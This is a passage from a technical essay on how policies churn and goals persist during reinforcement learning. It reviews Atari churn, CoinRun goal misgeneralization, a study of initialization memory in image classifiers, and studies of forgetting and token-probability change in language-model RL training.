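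Annealing may still affect which behavior remains. If the greedy action in a state is "left" 90% of the time and "right" the rest, an agent that stops training abruptly at a constant learning rate has a 10% chance of ending up with "right". With a falling learning rate, each estimate averages over more and more updates, so the agent is more likely to end up with "left", the action it usually favored. Annealing can bring out a tendency that churn had partly hidden, but this doesn't show when the tendency arose.

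A linear schedule also gives early training more weight. The first half of the updates receives 75% of the total step size, and the last tenth receives only 1%. Late experience can therefore do little to overturn what the agent has already learned, so the schedule itself creates a modest form of lock-in.

### A goal that persisted in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This pattern was consistent across random seeds.

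The agents sometimes touch the coin by accident on their way. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Such scores should therefore be compared with those of an agent that treats the coin as invisible, as Langosco and colleagues also did.

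They investigated the learned goal further by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, gave the highest value to standing at the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. So the policy had learned "move right" and the critic "get to the wall" as substitutes for the same reward.

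Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment is good evidence that a trained agent can have a stable proxy goal. It isn't evidence that early learning fixed the proxy, because running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level. Training therefore never favored seeking the coin, and the experiment did not test whether the proxy would survive correction. The agent could also have acquired the proxy late in training, since the main experiments tested trained agents and did not track when their goals appeared.

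The consistency across seeds suggests another explanation for the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. If moving right is easier to learn, most runs will learn it regardless of what happened in their first few thousand updates. An agent that lost the proxy halfway through training would probably learn it again.

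When the coin's position was random in 2% of training levels, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably. Judging by the baseline above, an agent that always runs right misses the coin in less than half of such levels, so it would have lost under 1% of its training reward. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

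These results show that a small penalty can prevent an agent from learning a proxy, but not that it can remove one already learned. Both experiments varied where the coin appeared but not when the variation began, so no agent had time to learn the proxy first. A test of lock-in would train an agent with the coin at the end of the level until it reliably ran right, then place coins randomly and measure how long the habit lasted. The early goal would be entrenched if the habit lasted much longer than an agent trained on mixed levels from the beginning takes to learn to seek the coin. The 2023 study provides weak evidence that goals can still change after training. Its ACE agent, which was designed to work out what a reward refers to, kept learning in the test levels without reward information and went back for the coin, while the standard agent stayed stuck.

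### Does noisy training erase the starting point?

Churn comes partly from noisy updates, and the same noise might also erase the effect of a network's initial weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They multiplied the random initial weights by different scales, kept the rest of the training setup the same, and compared test accuracy. They define initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the scales, so a value of zero means the initial scale no longer affects average test accuracy.

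With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a low learning rate, the starting point mattered a great deal. At a batch size of 128, every network learned its training images almost perfectly (at least 99.5% accuracy), but test accuracy ranged from 85% for the smallest initial weights to below 59% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the difference almost unchanged. The table gives initialization memory, in percentage points, for several training methods:

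| Training method | Batch size 16 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The first three rows support the idea that noise reduces the memory, because larger steps and smaller batches both weakened it. Das and colleagues summarize the effect of noise as the sum of η²/b over all updates, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. This explains why longer training at a low rate achieved so little. Running 17 times as many updates multiplies the sum by 17, but raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by 100.

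The penalty on large weights erased the initial scale more effectively than noise did. It directly shrinks whatever remains of that scale, and its effect grows with η rather than η². The same is true of Adam. R2D2 uses Adam and DoubleDQN uses a similar optimizer, so by analogy both may soon stop depending on the scale of their initial weights.

The analogy is loose because the experiments used one family of image classifiers on one dataset, CIFAR-10, where the network's behavior can't change the data it sees. They also tested memory of a random starting scale, which the network did not learn. The heavily primed SAC agent shows that early data can do damage that later updates don't repair. Still, the classifiers' training accuracy did not reveal that the starting point still mattered, and an agent's training score could hide the effects of early experience in the same way.

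### Answers that change during language-model training

A language model is also a stochastic policy. The text so far is the state, and the next token, a word or piece of a word, is the action. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a base model already trained to predict a large body of text. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that common methods penalize moving away from that base model or limit the size of each change. "Early behavior" can therefore mean behavior learned in pretraining or behavior at the beginning of reinforcement learning, and the evidence differs for the two.

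No study appears to have measured how many of a language model's preferred tokens change after a single update. The closest result is in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are correct, none is above average, so the prompt doesn't affect the update. Qin and colleagues call such a prompt mastered. When they retested mastered prompts later in training, some of the new answers were wrong in 269 of 1,275 retests, or about 21%.

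Because a mastered prompt produces no reward signal of its own, the researchers attribute the losses to updates driven by other prompts. This is the same mechanism as churn on Atari, but the 21% is not a churn rate, because the reviews came at varying intervals and chance alone could produce some of the failures. A model that solves a prompt 97% of the time will get at least one of eight answers wrong in about 22% of reviews, even if it doesn't change.

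A second experiment makes real change more likely. Starting from one saved model, the researchers reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below the level for immediate review. Luck wouldn't produce that trend, though the gap also includes the benefit of the extra training that reviewed prompts receive. Making reviews about 2% of the training prompts raised GRPO's average score on eight benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1. As with the CHAIN penalty, protecting earlier outputs improved the final result, so at least some of the change was harmful.

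Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared models over longer intervals. They saved eight copies of each model during GRPO training and had every copy answer the same questions, always choosing the most probable token. Answers often switched between correct and incorrect from one copy to the next. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the results were:

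| Benchmark | Final model correct | At least one copy correct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% |

The last row probably overstates how much the model lost. GPQA's questions have four options, so someone guessing at random eight times would get 90% of them right at least once. Guessing can't explain much of the difference on the two mathematics benchmarks, where the model has to produce the answer itself. But always taking the most probable token can turn a small shift in probability into a different choice, just as a greedy policy does. If two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a tiny update can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. The flips therefore show that answers are unstable, but they aren't evidence that the model's probabilities changed much.

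### What stays the same from the base model

Comparisons of a base model with its trained version, by contrast, suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most token probabilities nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' probabilities at every token of answers written by the trained model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO and more than 98% after training with SimpleRL. DAPO has no explicit penalty for diverging from the base model, so such a penalty can't be the only reason for the small differences.

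Most of these positions offered little choice to begin with, and the unchanged ones were mainly those where the base model was already confident. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same relationship for continuations of mathematical text, where the more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change. The softmax formula implies this, since a confident policy hardly moves. But how much of the base model survives also depends on the algorithm. DAPO changed some confident predictions too, and a method in *Rebellious Student* (2026) was over ten times as likely as its comparison methods to make a token its first choice when the base model had given that token a probability below 0.1%.

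Meng and colleagues had the base model write answers to mathematics competition problems but used the SimpleRL model's token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, or about 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the level of the trained model. Putting the base model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers in the same way removed the gain. So a network can keep nearly all of its pretrained token choices and still behave very differently on the task, whereas an Atari agent's actions can change across the state space while its score stays flat.

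To find out when the changes arise, the researchers compared saved copies from a DAPO run with the final model. The set of strongly changed tokens became similar to the final set only gradually, with a sharp rise in similarity near the end. This is some evidence against the idea that the first steps of reinforcement learning determine which tokens will change. The late rise is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a copy saved just before the end would resemble the final model in almost any run.

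Later training can also weaken abilities that a model already had. *CapTrack* (2026) trained models on legal data with GRPO and found that their capabilities fell by about 4% relative to the original models, with larger drops in instruction following and format compliance. The models therefore kept most of their capabilities, but the result does not cover values. A model could keep its skills and lose a trained value such as honesty, or the reverse.

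### How far the Atari results extend

The mechanism behind churn carries over best to language models because they also use the same weights for many inputs, and results on the mastered prompts show signs of it. Results with IMPALA suggest that a stochastic policy doesn't eliminate churn.

The rate of 9% per update doesn't apply to language models, because it is an average over the states of Atari games, for greedy choices between actions with nearly equal values. At many positions, a language model's next token is almost forced, and the model usually samples its tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. Its reinforcement learning is also much shorter. In a run of 200 updates, even 9% churn would mean only 18 changes per position, compared with about a million per state for DoubleDQN.

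The actual rate of churn per update would be easy to measure. Researchers could fix a set of partial texts that are not in the training batch, save the model before and after one update, and record how much the next-token probabilities changed and how often the most probable token changed. Repeating this at several points in the run would show whether the rate falls. It would also provide the missing baseline for comparing copies of a language model saved far apart in training.
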